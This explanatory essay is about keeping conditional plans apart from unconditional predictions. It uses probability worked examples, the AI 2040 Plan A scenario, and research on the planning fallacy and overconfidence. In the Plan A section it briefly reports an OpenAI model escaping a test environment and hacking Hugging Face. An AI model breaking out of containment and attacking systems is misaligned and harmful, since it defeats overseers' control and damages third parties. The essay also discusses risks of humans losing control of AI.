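# Training AI advisors to keep conditional plans distinct from unconditional predictions

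## What is the difference between a conditional plan and a prediction?

A conditional plan is a course of action whose stated result depends on conditions that may fail. A prediction is a statement about what will probably happen, taking into account the chance that things go wrong. For example, a founder might write in a plan, "If the regulator grants us a licence and we find a good distributor, we should hit our sales target." The same founder can predict, without contradiction, that the company has about a one-in-three chance of hitting that target.

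Business plans and policy proposals usually contain both conditional plans and predictions, and people now ask AI systems to write such documents. An AI advisor can mislead its user even if it describes every step correctly. It may call success likely because the plan assumes each earlier step will succeed, or it may leave out what has to go right. Human planners make the same mistakes, and psychologists have long studied a related one, the planning fallacy, in which people predict that their own project will go better or faster than similar past projects did.

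### Conditional, joint and unconditional probability

The conditional probability of an outcome is how likely it is if certain conditions hold. Mathematicians write it P(outcome | conditions) and read the bar as "given". The joint probability of several events is the chance that all of them happen. For two events, A and B, the two ideas fit together like this:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A third event adds one more factor, P(C | A and B). Each factor takes the earlier events as given, which people often forget. Multiplying the stand-alone chances of A, B and C gives the right answer only when the events are independent, meaning that learning whether one happened doesn't change the chances of the others. The steps of a plan are rarely independent. For example, a distributor is much more willing to sign with a firm that already has its licence.

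The unconditional probability of an outcome is how likely it is once the chance that the conditions fail is part of the sum. The law of total probability gives the recipe:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | conditions hold) × P(conditions hold) + P(outcome | conditions fail) × P(conditions fail)

The overall chance is an average of the chance if the conditions hold and the chance if they fail, weighted by how likely each case is. "Conditions fail" means that at least one of them fails. This average always falls between the two conditional figures, and it is close to the higher one only if the conditions are very likely to hold.

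"Unconditional" is a relative term, because every forecast relies on background assumptions, such as that the firm will still exist next year. An unconditional probability leaves out only the conditions that the plan itself depends on.

### A firm enters a new country

Suppose a firm plans to start selling in a new country. The plan depends on three conditions. The regulator must grant a licence, which has probability 0.7. A local distributor must sign, which has probability 0.6 if the firm has the licence. The firm must also hire someone to run the local office, which has probability 0.8 if it has both the licence and the distributor. If all three conditions hold, the firm meets its sales target with probability 0.75. If any of them fails, the probability is 0.10, because the firm might still meet the target another way, such as by selling online from abroad.

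All three conditions hold with probability 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336. Each is more likely than not, yet the chance of getting all of them is only about a third. The rest of the calculation follows the ways the plan can go:

| What happens | Chance of this | Chance of then meeting the target | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.336 | 0.75 | 0.2520 |
| No licence | 0.300 | 0.10 | 0.0300 |
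| Licence, but no distributor | 0.280 | 0.10 | 0.0280 |
| Licence and distributor, but no hire | 0.084 | 0.10 | 0.0084 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.3184 |

So the unconditional chance of meeting the target is about 0.32, not 0.75. Even if better execution made the firm certain to meet its target once everything was in place, the unconditional chance would rise only to 0.40, because two times out of three the firm never reaches that point.

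The forecast also changes as news comes in. Once the regulator grants the licence, the chance of meeting the target rises from 0.32 to 0.41. Signing a distributor then raises it to 0.62, and making the hire raises it to 0.75. The plan's headline figure is therefore a good forecast for a firm that already has the licence, the distributor and the hire, but the firm has none of these when the plan is written.

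When an outcome can happen only through the plan, the second half of the formula is zero. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated their forecast this way in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. To estimate the probability that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would exist by 2043, they listed the steps they considered necessary and took the joint probability of all of them. AI has advanced quickly since then, and their figure is no guide to current expectations, but the method shows how quickly a product of several factors shrinks. If a supposedly necessary step can be bypassed, the true probability is higher than the product, just as the firm's 0.32 is higher than the 0.25 in the top row of the table.

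### Two errors

Someone who turns the firm's plan into advice can go wrong in two ways. One is to give 0.75 as the forecast. Saying "We have a 75% chance of hitting the target" overstates the firm's prospects by 43 percentage points. The error is hard to spot because 0.75 is the correct answer to a different question, and anyone who checks the firm's analysis will find it there.

The other error is to state the target without its conditions: "The firm will open its local office in spring and reach its sales target by the end of the second year." This gives no probability that anyone could correct. A reader who doesn't know that the licence is still pending has to guess how certain the statement is, and may well take it as a promise.

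The two errors can occur separately. A memo might describe the licence, the distributor and the hire in detail, then give the overall likelihood of success as 75% when it is actually 32%. Another memo might give the correct 32% but omit the conditions, so its reader wouldn't know to lower the estimate to 10% if the regulator refused the licence. An advisor that has learned to calculate the overall probability correctly may still fail to disclose the conditions behind it, or vice versa.

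The firm could still be right to go ahead with the plan when the forecast is only 0.32. That depends on what entry costs, what success is worth and what else the firm could do with the money.

### Conditions the planner controls, and conditions it does not

The firm's three conditions call for different treatment, even though they look alike in the formula. The firm has a good deal of control over the hire. It can start the search early or offer more money, so the 0.8 partly reflects how hard the firm intends to try. The regulator decides whether to grant the licence, though a careful application helps. The firm has less control over the distributor than over the hire, but more than over the licence.

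When a condition is fully under the firm's control, its managers need to decide whether to meet it more than they need to know its probability. A bank considering a loan to the firm does need that probability, because firms often drop their own plans. Forcing a condition to come true can also make the conditional estimate misleading. The 0.75 may come from experience with firms that attracted a strong local manager because they were already attractive employers. A firm that gets its manager by paying double has met the condition, but its chances may still be lower than 0.75.

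Stipulated conditions are a third kind. The speaker assumes something for the sake of argument, as in "Suppose the exchange rate stays where it is," and makes no claim about how likely it is. Researchers who write scenarios do this deliberately. For example, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) described five futures for advanced AI, from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff, to clarify what follows from different assumptions without predicting any single outcome.

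A conditional probability can be mistaken for an unconditional prediction when its assumptions go unstated. Suppose all the firm's figures, including the 0.32, assume a steady exchange rate. Then 0.32 is itself a conditional probability. If the rate has a 0.8 chance of staying steady, and the firm would have only a 0.15 chance of meeting its target otherwise, the forecast falls to about 0.29. Nobody can give a forecast that doesn't assume a steady rate without those two extra numbers.

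### A real case: AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a long scenario published in July 2026, keeps these quantities unusually far apart. It comes from the AI Futures Project, whose executive director is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown of AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

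The group's announcement describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. Kokotajlo explained the difference in an interview, Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*. For *AI 2027*, the authors wrote down at each point what they thought was most likely to come next. For the new one, they assumed that the government does what they recommend. (Even a forecast of the earlier sort is not a claim that the whole story will probably come true. A long chain of most-likely next steps can be very unlikely as a whole, for the same reason that the firm's three likely conditions have a joint probability of a third.)

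The scenario contains all the kinds of condition described above. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably. American good sense is therefore a stipulation. China's agreement is a condition outside American control, and the authors work hard to argue that it could happen. Whether a condition is a choice depends on who is reading. An American president can decide to seek the deal, while the authors can only hope and argue for that decision.

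Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. In the interview he compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", which fits that estimate, since one chamber in six is about 17%. A few days later the Lawfare host said Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A had risen from 15% to 18%, and linked the rise to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo did not dispute the figure.

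The 5–20% is an unconditional probability, while the 15% is conditional on Plan A being carried out. Together they imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world carries out Plan A and avoids catastrophe. A reader who remembered only that Plan A has an 85% chance of ending well would be making the firm's mistake on a larger scale. By the law of total probability, the overall risk of catastrophe also depends on the risk without Plan A. If that risk were 50%, for illustration, the overall risk would be between 43% and 48%. Plan A would greatly reduce the danger if governments adopted it, but it hardly changes the overall forecast because they are unlikely to do so.

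Such calculations are only as good as the match between their conditions. Here the conditions match only loosely, because the 5–20% covers Plan A "or something like it", while the 15% is for Plan A alone. The difference could matter a lot. Kokotajlo described an exercise in which the players tried a cruder version of Plan A that limited computing power but didn't include open research. They made little progress on safety, a new government lifted the limits, and AI took over. He thought this had happened about twice.

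It also matters whether "Plan A happens" means that the two governments sign the deal or that they keep it until 2040. In the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), someone apparently on the Plan A team put the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040 at "more like 50%". If that is right, and the 15% covers every world in which the deal begins, then the risk of catastrophe after a breakdown can be at most 30%. Any higher, and breakdowns alone would push the total past 15%. But Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions, and he expects a collapsed deal to bring the race back. The estimates could still be coherent (consistent with the rules of probability), since the years of safety research before a collapse might lower the risk enough, and a deal can degrade without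 collapsing. Or the 15% might assume that the deal holds. A more exact statement of the plan's condition would show which reading is correct.

In conversation, Kokotajlo takes some care to distinguish plans from predictions. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether humanity would learn to make AI safe, given enough time, he said it probably would if it did Plan A really well. He then added that, all things considered, "we are not going to solve these problems in time". Quoting only half of that answer would misrepresent him as an optimist or a fatalist.

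His group's war games, in which players act as governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves, illustrate the same distinction. Around ten of about 100 games started from the assumption that the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, which is weak evidence about what such an agreement would lead to but no evidence that one will happen. The other games provide a little evidence about whether one will, since players had to reach any agreement themselves. Those players agreed to a drastic shutdown quite often, but usually too late.

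Even so, many readers had trouble telling what kind of statement they were reading. Mowshowitz reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario while the group was writing it, called it an optimistic forecast and objected that readers can't easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. Kokotajlo largely conceded the point to 80,000 Hours, saying that the group had noticed the problem before publication and written a supplement about it, but could have been clearer. His rule of thumb is that everything outside the main recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. Some details fit neither category, such as the dividend that the US government pays its citizens from the wealth AI creates, with a smaller one for foreigners. The authors recommend a dividend with some foreign aid. The smaller payment to foreigners is their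 guess at what a real government would do, and in the long run they would prefer equal shares.

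## Why do people treat "if it works" as "it will work"?

The readers who took *AI 2040* for a forecast misread someone else's plan, but people make the same mistake about their own plans, even when they know which conditions could fail. Psychologists have found several reasons for this. Some experiments show an error in conditional reasoning, in which people assume something in order to think it through, then answer as if it were settled. Others show only overconfidence, which is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. An overconfident forecaster may have considered every condition and still overestimate the chance of success, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

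### Supposing something makes it seem likelier

A planner has to suppose that the early steps succeed and work out what follows. Supposing this may be enough to raise the planner's confidence that they will. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be or imagining that it was.

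Koehler argued that when people explain a claim, they temporarily assume it is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. They should drop the assumption afterward, but by then it has changed how they frame the problem, how they read the evidence and what further information they look for, each in ways that favor the claim over its rivals. If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a claim as true, such as writing a plan, will raise their confidence in it.

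The effect appears even when people know that the event is invented. In the first demonstration, in 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something hypothetical, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants came to think the patient more likely to do what they had explained (Hirt and Markman, 1995, *Multiple Explanation*).

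Hirt and Markman then ran their own version with 307 students. Each student read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, and saw four of each firefighter's answers on a test of risk-taking. Two of each firefighter's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the answers showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students had to imagine that risk-takers make better firefighters and write down why that might be so. Others had to explain why risk-takers might do worse. All the students then estimated the true correlation on a scale from −1 to 1.

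Students who had explained nothing estimated the correlation at 0.32 on average, perhaps because they already thought that boldness helps firefighters. Those who had explained why risk-taking helps estimated it at 0.65, and those who had explained why it hurts estimated it at −0.17. All the groups were about equally confident, so the students' confidence gave them no sign that the writing task had influenced their estimates.

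A second explanation removed the effect. Some students explained one relationship and then a different one, and their average estimates were between 0.26 and 0.33, close to those of students who had explained nothing. Explaining why there might be no relationship worked as well as explaining the opposite one. The reasons students gave for their estimates suggest that the second task started them thinking about other possibilities, including some they had never had to explain. A later experiment in the same paper found that how well the second explanation works depends on how plausible people find it, which matters for plans.

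These experiments concern conditional reasoning directly, because the groups differed only in what they had supposed. The firefighter task differs from planning in that the students had no stake in the answer. But Hirt and Markman cite studies that found the same effect for elections, sporting events and people's own success at an upcoming word puzzle. In one study the added confidence lasted at least a week.

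### Doubts that never reach the forecast

In *The Role of Construal Processes in Overconfident Predictions About the Self and Others* (1990), Dale Griffin, David Dunning and Lee Ross tested more directly whether people take their own assumptions for granted when they make ordinary forecasts. They asked participants to estimate how much time or money they would spend in briefly sketched situations, and to give a range around each estimate to show how sure they were. Participants had to fill in the missing details themselves. Telling some of them to assume that their reading of the situation was correct made almost no difference to their ranges.

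Telling people to assume a particular scenario should have changed their predictions. Suppose a student predicts what she will spend on dinner with friends. She pictures a noodle bar, where she would spend $15 to $25, but her friends may choose a steakhouse, where she would spend $60 to $90. A range that allows for both has to be wide. If someone tells her to assume the noodle bar, her range should shrink to $15 to $25. If she gives $15 to $25 both times, her first answer already assumed the noodle bar, even though she offered it as an unconditional forecast.

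A forecaster's answer might reasonably stay the same if she is rightly certain of her reading of the situation, or if the outcome would be much the same on any reading. But when Griffin, Dunning and Ross had people work through other ways the situation might turn out, they widened their ranges. They could have doubted their reading earlier, but hadn't allowed for that doubt until prompted.

This experiment comes closer than any other on this subject to the error of the firm that gives 0.75 as its chance of meeting its sales target. If the firm's managers are told to assume they will get the licence, the distributor and the hire, a sound forecast rises from 0.32 to 0.75. If their forecast was already 0.75 and doesn't change, it never included the chance of failing to get them.

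*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) connects the 1990 result with a wider habit that psychologists call naive realism. People don't fully notice that their view of a situation is an interpretation, so they allow too little for error in it when they predict what others will do. A manager who pictures a friendly regulator may not list "the regulator is friendly" among the plan's conditions, because she sees it as a fact.

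### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. Oddly, people commit it even when they know that most similar projects ran late. In one famous example, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, thought the error was easiest to study in everyday tasks, and ran five experiments with university students.

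In the first study, the researchers telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each for three completion dates: a realistic one, one for "if everything went as well as it possibly could", and one for if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each student handed in the thesis.

| What the students predicted | Average prediction | Students who finished by their date |
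|---|---|---|
| Date if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Realistic date | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Date if everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |
| Actual time taken | 55.5 days | |

(The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.)

The answers to the first and third questions are conditional forecasts, and the answer to the second is unconditional. On average, the students' realistic dates were 6.5 days after their best-case dates, but they finished their theses 28 days after the best-case dates. The students had allowed for some delay, but less than a quarter of what occurred. More than half of them missed even their worst-case dates.

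Even so, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor could have used the predictions to estimate the order in which students would finish, but not the dates.

In the second experiment, students chose tasks they intended to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% sure they would finish their academic tasks by the time they predicted, but they finished 37% of them by then. For other tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%. Buehler and colleagues told half the students that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions, which should have discouraged them from overstating their confidence to look good. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest.

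In the third experiment, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project, and 67 of the recordings were usable. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about the plan, such as when to start, which computer to use, and how far to get by Wednesday. Possible future problems made up 3%, and past problems 1%. In effect, the students described a conditional plan and gave its end date as their prediction. The recordings don't prove that this caused the optimism. Students who mentioned the past were not significantly more likely to finish on time, but so few mentioned it that the comparison had little chance of finding a difference.

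Kahneman and Tversky's distinction between two ways of forecasting helps explain this. A person who takes the inside view works from the details of the project, while someone who takes the outside view asks how similar projects turned out. The inside view tends to produce a conditional forecast, because the planner imagines each step succeeding. The outside view largely avoids this, because past projects ran into illness, broken printers and slow supervisors at the usual rate, and the time they took already includes those delays, along with delays from problems nobody would have thought to list.

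People often have such a record and don't use it. In a classroom survey, students told Buehler and colleagues that they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than expected. To test whether a reminder would help, the fourth experiment gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. On average, they predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, so recalling past assignments had no clear effect.

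A third group of students had to connect the past with the present by working out when they would finish if they ran as close to the deadline as usual, then writing a plausible story of how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Sixty percent finished by their predicted time, compared with 38% of the second group and 29% of the first.

Even so, the third group's individual forecasts still missed by about two days on average, as the other groups' did, but they were now as likely to be late as early. Removing a bias helps someone who manages a hundred such projects more than someone who relies on a single date. Reference-class forecasting, a later method that starts from the record of similar projects, takes the outside view further than this experiment did.

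The students seem to have stayed optimistic by explaining away their past delays. When they described finishing a project late, they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that project. They did this less when explaining a friend's lateness. In the fifth experiment, other students predicted when participants in the fourth would finish. These observers made more use of past behaviour and overestimated how long the participants would take.

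Asking planners to imagine failure may not change their predictions. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues had people describe a pessimistic story of how a task might go before predicting when they would complete it. The pessimistic stories did not change the predictions, and people found them less plausible than optimistic ones. This fits the qualification that Hirt and Markman attached to their own remedy. Planners can describe what might go wrong and still give it no weight if they consider it implausible.

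It is unclear how much of the planning fallacy is an error of conditional reasoning. The thesis students' dates and the recorded thoughts both suggest that people forecast from a plan in which little goes wrong, but wishful thinking could produce the same dates. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations as clearly as the study by Griffin, Dunning and Ross, which tested whether changing the assumption changed the forecast.

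### Why a detailed plan seems likelier to succeed

Adding a step to a plan cannot raise the chance that the whole plan happens. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman named and studied in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

In one of their experiments, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts to estimate probabilities for the following year. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, since they include it. Yet the analysts' average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few large answers from dominating) was 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension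 and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

An analyst who hears about an invasion can see at once why relations would be suspended, while one who hears only about the suspension may struggle to think of a cause. P(suspension | invasion) is fairly high, and this seems to raise analysts' estimates of the probability that both will happen. This looks like an error of conditional reasoning, though no analyst contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Both groups also gave tiny estimates, so they can hardly have been giving the conditional probability as their answer.

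The same thing happens with each step added to a business plan. Adding the distributor and the hire to "We will get a licence" cuts its probability by more than half, but the longer version reads better because the reader can see how each step makes the next possible. *Regulatory Focus and the probability estimates* summarises earlier research finding that people generally overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will, as Maya Bar-Hillel reported in 1973.

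Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, describes how the wording of a possibility affects its judged probability. The theory starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, and that the same event can get a different probability under a different description. Each description gathers some amount of support from the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total:

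P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

An event's support usually grows when someone spells out the particular ways it could happen. Suppose a manager's support for "we meet the target" is 3 and for "we miss it" is 2. She will put the chance of success at 3/5, or 0.6. Now a colleague replaces "we miss it" with four descriptions: the regulator refuses the licence (support 1.5), no distributor signs (1.5), the firm can't find a manager (0.5), or customers don't buy (1). The support for missing the target has grown to 4.5, so her estimate of the chance of success falls to 3/7.5, or 0.4, even though nobody has learned anything new about the regulator or the customers.

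An ordinary plan does the reverse, describing the route to success in detail and leaving failure as a single vague alternative, if it mentions failure at all. Support theory therefore predicts inflated confidence even in a reader who has no stake in the plan. The theory applies well beyond conditional reasoning. For example, naming a candidate for an award can make that candidate seem more likely to win.

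People who see only the finished plan may be especially prone to this mistake. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, had people identify 60 countries from their outlines and a few facts, such as population and literacy rate. The guessers were right 32% of the time and put their chance of being right at 38% on average. Other people, who saw the same clues and a guesser's answer, put it at 50%. The guessers probably still had in mind other countries they had just considered, whereas the observers saw only one name. Asking observers to write down an alternative first did not lower their confidence.

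The result reversed when participants had to choose actions to bring a quantity into a desired range. In that task, the people choosing were more confident than those watching. Planning is more like this task than like naming countries, which suggests that an outsider will often judge a plan better than its author. But an outsider who sees only the polished document, and none of the options the author rejected, loses some of that advantage. People in all the roles were generally overconfident, so neither kind of judge was reliable.

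### Do professional advisors do better?

Lawyers' forecasts affect whether their clients sue, settle or go to trial. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to pick a case that they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. The lawyers stated the least they would count as a win and the probability of achieving that or better. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 of the cases, most of which had settled out of court.

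The lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance on average, and 57% of them met their goal. The gap was much wider among confident lawyers. Lawyers in civil cases who put their chances above 75% gave an average of 81% and succeeded 63% of the time. Lawyers who gave 45% or less were too pessimistic, averaging about 27% but succeeding in 48% of their cases. Random error in the forecasts would produce some of this pattern, since the highest estimates include many that are too high by chance and the lowest include many that are too low. It would not explain why the overall average was too high.

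Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. One reason may be that lawyers misremember their results. When the researchers asked afterwards, 66% believed they had met their original minimum goal. A lawyer who counts some of her losses as wins will see little reason to lower her next forecast. She also has a professional motive to sound sure, since clients want a lawyer who believes in their case.

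The researchers asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fall short before they gave a probability. Many named real conditions, such as the strength of the evidence or an unpredictable jury. Only 3% gave the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side as their first reason. The average forecast was 64.3%, the same as among the lawyers who weren't asked for reasons. So a list of conditions in a lawyer's advice doesn't show that the lawyer took them into account when estimating the probability.

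That null result is harder to interpret than the one from Griffin, Dunning and Ross. The lawyers may have already allowed for the weaknesses in their cases, though not by enough, so that listing them added nothing, or they may have listed the weaknesses and then ignored them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed a second forecast from each lawyer, such as the chance of success if the key witness performs well. Without one, the study shows that these professional advisors were overconfident, but not whether they reported a conditional probability as an unconditional one.

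### How common is unrealistic optimism?

Some psychologists think the literature exaggerates how optimistic people are. Armor and Sackett (2006), in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, point out that many studies ask about distant or imaginary outcomes, such as whether a healthy student will one day need dentures. Nobody can check the answers, and people face no consequences for getting them wrong.

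They compared predictions about real and hypothetical tasks. In the first experiment, 38 students predicted how well they would do in a scavenger hunt. Half knew they were about to take part. The others thought the question was hypothetical and learned only after answering that they would have to do the hunt too. Across three experiments of this kind, people who expected to do the task predicted their performance very accurately. Those who didn't expect to do it overestimated their performance, often by a large margin, and their predictions had no correlation with their actual performance.

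A prediction about a hypothetical task is a conditional forecast, such as "If I did the hunt, I would do this well." Plans contain the same kind of statement, and people were more optimistic in making it than in predicting how they would do when the event was real. A fourth experiment suggested that people thought no less hard about hypothetical tasks. The uncertainty surrounding those tasks seems to have given them more room for optimism. A plan written two years before anyone has to carry it out also leaves plenty of room for optimism.

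Armor and Sackett's results also don't refute the planning fallacy. The students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments knew they would have to finish their theses and essays, and they were still too optimistic about when. A scavenger hunt that starts in a few minutes has fewer chances to go wrong than a thesis, and is perhaps less tempting to put off.

Evidence from industry is mixed too. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, compares forecast and actual figures in two sets of projects. The second set showed little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration. Small delays were common, but they were about the same for large projects as for small ones. The analysis also found that performance depended on how clients chose contractors and bought services, which an explanation based only on the planners' psychology would leave out. Buehler and colleagues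 also note that the promoters of a large public project may deliberately understate its cost to get it approved, in which case they are not mistaking "it will work if we are lucky" for "it will work".

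## When is it reasonable to plan on an unlikely assumption?

Some people plan as if things will go well while knowing that they probably won't, which is different from the planning fallacy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for instance, recommends a course of action that it gives only a 5–20% chance of happening. A forecaster has to weigh every possible outcome by its likelihood, but a planner has limited time and money and should spend them where they will change the result, even if that is in a situation that will probably never arise.

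### Where effort changes the result

Suppose a small campaign group wants parliament to pass a law, and an election is coming. There is a 0.1 chance that no party wins a majority. Small parties would then have bargaining power, and giving them a finished bill would raise the law's chance of passing from 0.20 to 0.50. There is a 0.9 chance that one party wins outright. In that case the group can only lobby the new ministers, which would raise the law's chance from 0.01 to 0.03. The group has time to draft the bill or to prepare its lobbying, but not both.

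| What the group does | Chance that this work is useful | Gain if it is | Expected gain | Overall chance that the law passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the bill | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.059 |
| Prepares to lobby | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| Neither | | | | 0.029 |

The group should draft the bill, even though it will probably never use it. The law has a 50% chance of passing if no party wins a majority and the bill is ready, but the group's overall forecast should stay at only about 6%.

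The group still needs an honest estimate of how likely that election result is. Drafting the bill is the better choice only if that chance, p, is above 0.0625, where p × 0.30 equals (1 − p) × 0.02. If the true chance is 0.05, lobbying is worth 0.019 and the bill only 0.015. The group should write its estimate down before it starts drafting because, if Koehler is right that supposing something true makes it seem more likely, months of work on the bill will raise the group's estimate of the result it depends on.

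The argument for planning on success is even stronger when effort multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes this pattern in his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a start-up that makes drones for buying and selling goods, and Coral, a computer security expert, thinks the drones will never be secure.

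Suppose some work multiplies a project's odds of success by five. A project with a 15% chance of success rises to 47%, and one with a 50% chance rises to 83%. A project that was already 99% likely to succeed gains less than one percentage point. Coral puts the odds against the drone project at a million to one, and the same work would only reduce them to 200,000 to one. Effort raises the chance of success most when the outcome is uncertain. A planner who doesn't know whether her problem is easy, hopeless or somewhere in between can therefore reasonably plan as if it is in between, because her work would make little difference otherwise.

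### Playing to your outs

Players of the card game Magic: The Gathering use the same reasoning when they are losing. An "out" is a card that could still save the game. A player who is far behind will almost always lose if she only tries to limit her losses, so she does better to work out which cards could save her and play as though she will draw one. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends this attitude to people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who thought their chances were so poor that they should aim to "die with dignity" by improving the odds, even slightly. Ladish thought the two strategies were identical but found "playing to your outs" a less depressing name.

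The card player in Ladish's example knows that she will probably lose. Ladish also warns that someone with a real problem, unlike a card player, has no list of possible outs and may have to spend most of her time looking for one. If she finds none, she should keep looking rather than settle for the closest thing to one.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber makes the mistake that Ladish warns against. She wonders whether she should assume that everything Coral says is false, since she can win only if it is. When Coral asks whether she often says this, Amber replies that she does whenever winning starts to look unlikely. Coral can just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but thinks that doing it repeatedly is "sheer madness".

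Arithmetic supports Coral's view. If Amber makes three convenient, independent assumptions, each with a 0.3 chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. Her plan then suits a situation that has less than a 3% chance of occurring. Each assumption seemed like a modest stretch when she made it, and she hasn't kept track of how many she has made.

Working on a plan can be worthwhile even if its assumptions probably won't all hold. Ladish thinks any workable plan for avoiding an AI catastrophe will need several things to go right, and that someone can reasonably work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. If three necessary parts each have a 0.3 chance of success, doubling the chance of one doubles the chance that all three succeed, from 0.027 to 0.054. With enough at stake, that could be a very good use of a career, though it would still be wrong to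 tell anyone that the plan will probably work.

Yudkowsky has another objection to betting on a convenient assumption. He expects that if a very hard problem turns out to be soluble, it will be through an opportunity nobody predicted, and that people who kept facing the likely situation will be readiest to use it. Someone who has staked everything on a different piece of luck may lack the resources and knowledge to respond. This objection hardly applies to the campaign group, which can list the possible election results in advance. It matters much more in a new field, where the planner can't list the possibilities, let alone give them probabilities.

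### Weighting instead of conditioning

Conditioning on a scenario means reasoning as if it were certain. A planner can instead weight each scenario by separately estimating how plausible it is and how much her effort would achieve in it, then multiplying the two. The campaign group did this when it compared 0.030 with 0.018.

Weighting becomes more useful when there are many scenarios. Imagine that political appetite for AI regulation will fall somewhere on a scale from 0 to 10, with low values more likely than high ones. An advocate can achieve the most if it lands near 5. With much less appetite, any law that passes will be too weak, and with much more, a good law will pass without her. With one plausible choice of curves, about two thirds of the good she could do lies between 4 and 6, but the chance of appetite falling in that range is only 20%.

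An advocate who conditioned on a value near 5 might write a similar plan, but she would forget the 80% chance that the appetite falls outside that range. She might also put as much effort into preparing for 7 as for 3, though 3 is more than twice as likely. She might even stop watching the scenarios she had set aside. If she is working on a scenario with a 5% chance and finds a way to make progress in one with a 10% chance, she may need to change her plan completely.

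A planner also needs the overall chance of success to decide whether to continue at all. A player who resigns from a card game can't win it, but she can do something else instead. Suppose she values a win at $100 and the benefits of resigning early at $1. She should resign once her chance of winning falls below 1%. If she thinks only about the games in which she draws the card she needs, she will never resign, however low her chance of winning.

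The same mistake could cost the firm from the earlier example a lot of money. Suppose meeting the sales target is worth $3 million, missing it is worth nothing, and entering the country costs $1 million. If the managers use the conditional figure of 0.75, entry seems to be worth $2.25 million, far more than it costs. With the unconditional figure of 0.32, it is worth about $0.96 million, slightly less than it costs. But if the firm can wait for the regulator's decision before spending the $1 million, it should prepare the plan now and enter only if it gets the licence. A licence would raise the chance of meeting the target to 0.41 and the expected value of entry to about $1.24 million.

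Yudkowsky's Coral defends business plans for a similar reason. She tells Amber that every start-up's plan turns out to be wrong, but writing one shows which beliefs to test first and which results should cause alarm. A plan can do this only if its author labels the assumptions as assumptions.

### An exercise with a puzzle game

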